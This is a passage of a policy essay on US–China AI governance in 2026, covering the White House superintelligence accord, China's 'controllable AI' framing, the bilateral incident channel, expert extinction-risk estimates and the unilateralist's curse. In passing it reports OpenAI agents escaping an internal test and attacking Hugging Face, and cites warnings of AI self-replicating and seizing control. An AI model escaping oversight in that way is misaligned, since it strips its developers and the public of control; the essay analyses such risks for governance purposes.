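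In September 2026, amid calls for a slowdown, President Trump said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that a smart president was the only safeguard the country needed. On 26 September, the day after Xi Jinping ended a state visit to Washington, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). He sounded a little more cautious at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him calling the technology "almost completely good" but adding, "We have to be careful." In the same remarks he opposed any global rules that would "control or stifle" it.

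If Trump meant these statements literally, he believes that the winner of the AI race would gain a very large advantage and that the risk is small. A government that believed both would race with or without a penalty clause. But Trump was also speaking to voters, investors, and a rival from whom he would want to hide any worry, so his private view may be different.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. An auditor could be useful, given how long OpenAI took to notice what its agents were doing. But the accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". The government gave up nothing by signing, and a company that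 thinks its next model is safe can still release it.

### China

Chinese leaders talk about control more often. When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Xinhua report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xi had told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI safety to a car's brakes, saying nobody can accelerate with confidence without them.

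"Controllable" is ambiguous here. Chinese officials have long used the word for technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers, and it can also describe a chatbot that avoids forbidden political subjects. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a government-backed standards committee issued in September 2024, refers to runaway AI more clearly. It warns that AI might one day acquire resources on its own, copy itself and try to take control from people. The second edition, a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its guiding principles. Part of the Chinese state has therefore described the danger more plainly than the American plan does, though the framework is guidance and not law.

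China's binding AI rules mostly address risks other than runaway AI. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. This slows releases and costs money, but the assessment concentrates on what the chatbot says, so a model could pass it and still act against its operators. The rules also apply to public services, not to internal tests like the one in which OpenAI's agents escaped.

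### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying, at least publicly, to beat the United States to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Many of those actors work in the technology industry, which benefits from the story.

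Chinese policy has put more weight on using AI widely than on building a superintelligence. A State Council plan of August 2025 aimed for more than 70 per cent uptake of AI devices and agents by 2027. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says Chinese buyers have ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best processor they can get under an American licence, because China wants to build its own. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that he thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. The small orders suggest that China is not racing to build a superintelligence, since a government convinced that a few months would decide the future of the world would surely buy every chip it could.

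There is some evidence on the other side. Roussel and colleagues mention that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. A secret state project could also exist.

Even if China is not racing, fear of its own AI may not be the reason. A shortage of chips would also hold it back, as would a belief that superintelligence is a distant fantasy. In either case, its restraint would end if it got the chips or changed its mind. Rendall and colleagues worry that American talk of a race could end that restraint by persuading Beijing that it has to join in.

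### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's statement in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue. During Xi's state visit a few days later, the two governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold another round of talks in November. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the Chinese account of the agreement.

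The White House called these talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump and his officials now use "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name is not evidence that the two governments were discussing machines far smarter than people.

Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. He also said that either side would be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents. A week later, there was still no public information about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

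The Shenzhen summit on 19 November added an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Bessent announced it on American television, but VOA notes that no written statement from the summit included it. Neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance. The understanding concerns commanders who deliberately hand a decision to a machine, not a system that escapes control.

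*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, gives 27 November as the date of the second round of US–China talks on AI. Three days earlier, in the Caixin commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposed that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such rules would apply before an accident, when a penalty can still influence a government that does not expect an accident.

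A channel for states to report AI incidents to each other could make self-deterrence work a little better. Officials in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise could not tell a Chinese attack from an escaped American AI, and a prompt admission from the other side would help in such cases. But the sender must first recognise the incident as its own, and OpenAI took a week to do so after the attack on Hugging Face began. The sender must also be willing to admit it, and Soviet officials were unwilling to do so after Sverdlovsk.

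### What either government has given up

| Act | What it costs the government or its companies | Evidence of fear of its own AI |
|---|---|---|
| American limits on chip exports to China | Lost sales and possible Chinese retaliation | Little, because they slow down China's developers and not America's |
| American licences for H200 sales to China | Part of the lead over China | Little; trade is a simpler explanation |
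| The White House accord | Audits and paperwork for companies that keep to it | Little, because nothing compels them |
| Chinese checks on public chatbots | Slower releases | Little, because the checks are mostly about content |
| Few Chinese orders for H200s | Slower progress for Chinese developers | Little; self-reliance is a simpler explanation |
| The planned incident channel | Embarrassment for whichever side has to use it | Some, if either side reports its own accident |

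Several of these acts were costly, but fear of one's own AI is not the most likely explanation for any of them. The most expensive is probably the American restriction on chips, which Washington tightened again days before the Shenzhen summit. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China threatened countermeasures. The United States is clearly willing to accept losses to slow a rival's AI, but it has not made a comparable sacrifice to slow its own.

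### Where officials expect the harm to fall

Neither government seems to have said publicly how much of the harm from its own runaway AI it expects to fall on its own people and how much on others, so there is no direct evidence on whether officials expect blowback. Bessent said the dialogue was meant to protect both countries, and a warning channel is useful only if an incident in one country can affect the other. This suggests that officials expect some of the harm to cross borders, but it doesn't show how much they expect.

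American officials are more specific about Chinese AI. TechRadar reports that Bessent thinks American laboratories must keep their lead to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI. A government that thinks this way can be very worried about AI and still speed up its own programme, because it attributes the danger to its rival's work.

### How far informed estimates differ

A minister who asked experts how large the risk is would get answers that differ more than fiftyfold. Some of the best-known estimates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) debated AI specialists. Others come from a 2023 survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers and from public remarks by Elon Musk of xAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

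| Who gave the estimate | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.4 per cent (median) |
| AI specialists in the same tournament, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3 per cent (median) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent loss of human power | About 5 per cent (median) |
| Musk, 2025 | "Annihilation" | 20 per cent |
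| Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25 per cent |

The questions differ, so wording explains part of the spread. The two surveys also predate the incidents of 2026 and most of the systems now in use. But people who answered the same question still disagreed widely. In the 2023 survey, 38 to 51 per cent of researchers, depending on the wording, saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster on the scale of extinction.

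Disagreement on this scale can change a government's decision. In the earlier stag-hunt example, a state preferred to race alone if it put the risk below 10 per cent. Two ministers who both knew the arguments could each rely on respectable experts, yet one could put the risk above 10 per cent and the other below it.

A high estimate does not guarantee restraint either. Amodei and Musk, who gave the highest figures in the table, both run companies that build advanced AI. Amodei has long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who care about safety should be at the frontier. His reasoning resembles that of the United States in Katzke and Futerman's example, where it fears a rival's superintelligence more than a 10 per cent risk from its own.

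### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), by Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, describes a problem that arises when several well-meaning actors can each take a harmful step that the others can neither stop nor undo. Whoever is most optimistic about the step then decides the outcome.

Let q be the chance that a given state wrongly judges the risk acceptable, and let n be the number of states able to go ahead. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one proceeds is

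1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If each state independently has a 20 per cent chance (q) of wrongly proceeding, two states both hold back with probability 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent, so at least one proceeds 36 per cent of the time. With five states, at least one proceeds 67 per cent of the time.

Governments are unlikely to err fully independently, because they read the same research and learn of the same accidents. Suppose that half the time this shared evidence leads every state to the same judgement, right or wrong, and that the rest of the time each state judges separately.

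| Number of states | At least one proceeds: independent errors | At least one proceeds: partly shared errors | All proceed: independent errors | All proceed: partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 28% | 4% | 12% |
| 5 | 67% | 44% | 0.03% | 10% |
| 10 | 89% | 55% | Almost 0% | 10% |

Shared evidence makes it less likely that one state will go ahead because it alone underestimates the risk, but more likely that all states will make the same mistake. It helps most if it also makes each state's judgement more accurate. If better testing halved q, each state's chance of wrongly proceeding, to 10 per cent, the chance that at least one state proceeds would fall to 19 per cent for two states and 41 per cent for five, even if their errors were independent.

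A 20 per cent chance that a state wrongly proceeds is not a pessimistic assumption. Suppose the true risk is 10 per cent and a state holds back if it puts the risk above 5 per cent, as in the first case in the opening section. If its estimates are right on average and about two-thirds of them fall within a factor of 2.3 of the truth, it will wrongly proceed 20 per cent of the time.[^] If about two-thirds fall within a factor of 10 instead, it will do so 38 per cent of the time. At that rate, at least one of two states with independent estimates would proceed 62 per cent of the time, and at least one of five would do so 91 per cent of the time.

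The number of decision-makers also depends on how each government regulates its companies. The White House accord leaves the final judgement to the six companies that signed it. If each had an independent 20 per cent chance of misjudging the risk, at least one would go ahead 74 per cent of the time. A binding national rule could replace the six judgements with one, which could still be wrong.

Rendall and colleagues point out that a state that discovers how to keep advanced AI under control can share the method, and that others will probably adopt it because no state wants to lose control. The United States did something similar during the Cold War when it gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But a government will pay for the method or accept a delay only if it believes it might lose control.

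### The case for enforcement against those who disbelieve

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for an international ban on superintelligence. On the book's website, *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* answers the objection that some country would cheat with a direct statement of the self-deterrence claim. It argues that no leader who understood the danger would want to cheat, and that such leaders would sign a treaty and help enforce it "out of fear for their own lives".

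Yudkowsky and Soares think people who expect cheating are imagining a leader who sees a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. They accept that a reckless state might take that gamble. By the earlier crossover formula, it would race alone unless it considered doom more than 19 times as bad as victory was good. With the odds reversed, it would hold back unless it considered victory more than 19 times as good as doom was bad. They believe the true odds are worse still, because nobody is close to being able to control a superintelligence.

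Yudkowsky and Soares's argument therefore depends on what counts as understanding. If understanding means agreeing that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would almost certainly kill everyone, leaders who understand will stop, but most of the experts surveyed above do not understand by that definition. If it means knowing the evidence and the arguments, many people who understand put the risk at 5 per cent or less, roughly the gamble that the two concede a state might take.

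Their historical example is also weak. They write that even North Korea has not used its nuclear weapons, because its leaders know that nobody wins a nuclear war. But North Korea would lose mainly because its enemies would strike back, so the threat of retaliation restrains it more than fear of its own bombs does.

Yudkowsky and Soares still want enforcement, because some leaders may never be convinced of the danger. They call for monitoring, heavy pressure on any state that builds a superintelligence and, as a last resort, military force. They cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. Like the sabotage discussed earlier, such force could deter even a leader who dismisses runaway AI as nonsense. The threat would also be more credible than most, because the states making it would believe their own survival was at stake.

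The threat of force is much less credible against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, because unlike Iran they have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, though they don't rule it out if one side seemed about to gain a decisive advantage. A coalition of worried governments could probably restrain a smaller state that didn't believe in the risk. If that state were the United States or China, the others would have to rely mostly on persuasion, economic pressure or covert sabotage.

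### Whether perceived risk is rising

Roussel and colleagues are more hopeful about persuasion. They argue that the perceived harm from uncontrolled AI has been rising since 2023 and already drives state policy. If they are right, self-deterrence should be getting stronger without threats. Their evidence is mostly from 2023 and 2024, and much of what it describes has since changed.

| Indicator | What Roussel and colleagues cite | What happened next |
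|---|---|---|
| Expert warnings | A 2023 letter with over 30,000 signatures asked for a six-month pause | No pause followed, and Musk, who signed it, launched xAI the same year |
| Public opinion | In 2023, 61 per cent of Americans thought AI endangered humanity | Concern remained high: in 2025, 64 per cent wanted no superintelligence until it was proven safe |
| American regulation | President Biden's October 2023 order made developers share safety test results | Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025 |
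| International summits | 28 countries signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on catastrophic risks | The United States and Britain declined to sign the statement of the 2025 Paris summit |
| Government safety institutes | Britain and the United States founded theirs after Bletchley | Both dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025, but went on testing models |

The warnings and the polls have held up better than the government action, which matters most for self-deterrence. All the polls are American, so they provide little evidence about opinion in China. Two of the preprint's seven co-authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter and commissioned one of the polls. The institute campaigns for the moratorium that the preprint defends, though this does not make the figures wrong.

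Events since the preprint appeared in May 2026 give it more support. The attack on Hugging Face was a real loss of control, and within months Washington and Beijing were discussing how to warn each other about such incidents. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer and a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared his essay and called for a ban. Concern has probably grown among some politicians and developers, but Trump rejected a slowdown in the same months, and no government is known to have paused its own AI programme.

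Leonard Dung co-wrote both this preprint and the article in which Rendall and colleagues warn that states may be too complacent about rogue AI. The two positions are compatible, because perceived risk can rise for years and still be far too low. Rendall and colleagues also expect some complacency to persist even as the evidence improves. If developers appear to have brought human-level AI under control, governments may assume that the same methods will work on something much more capable. They see a precedent in nuclear deterrence, which governments treat as permanently reliable because it has not failed yet.
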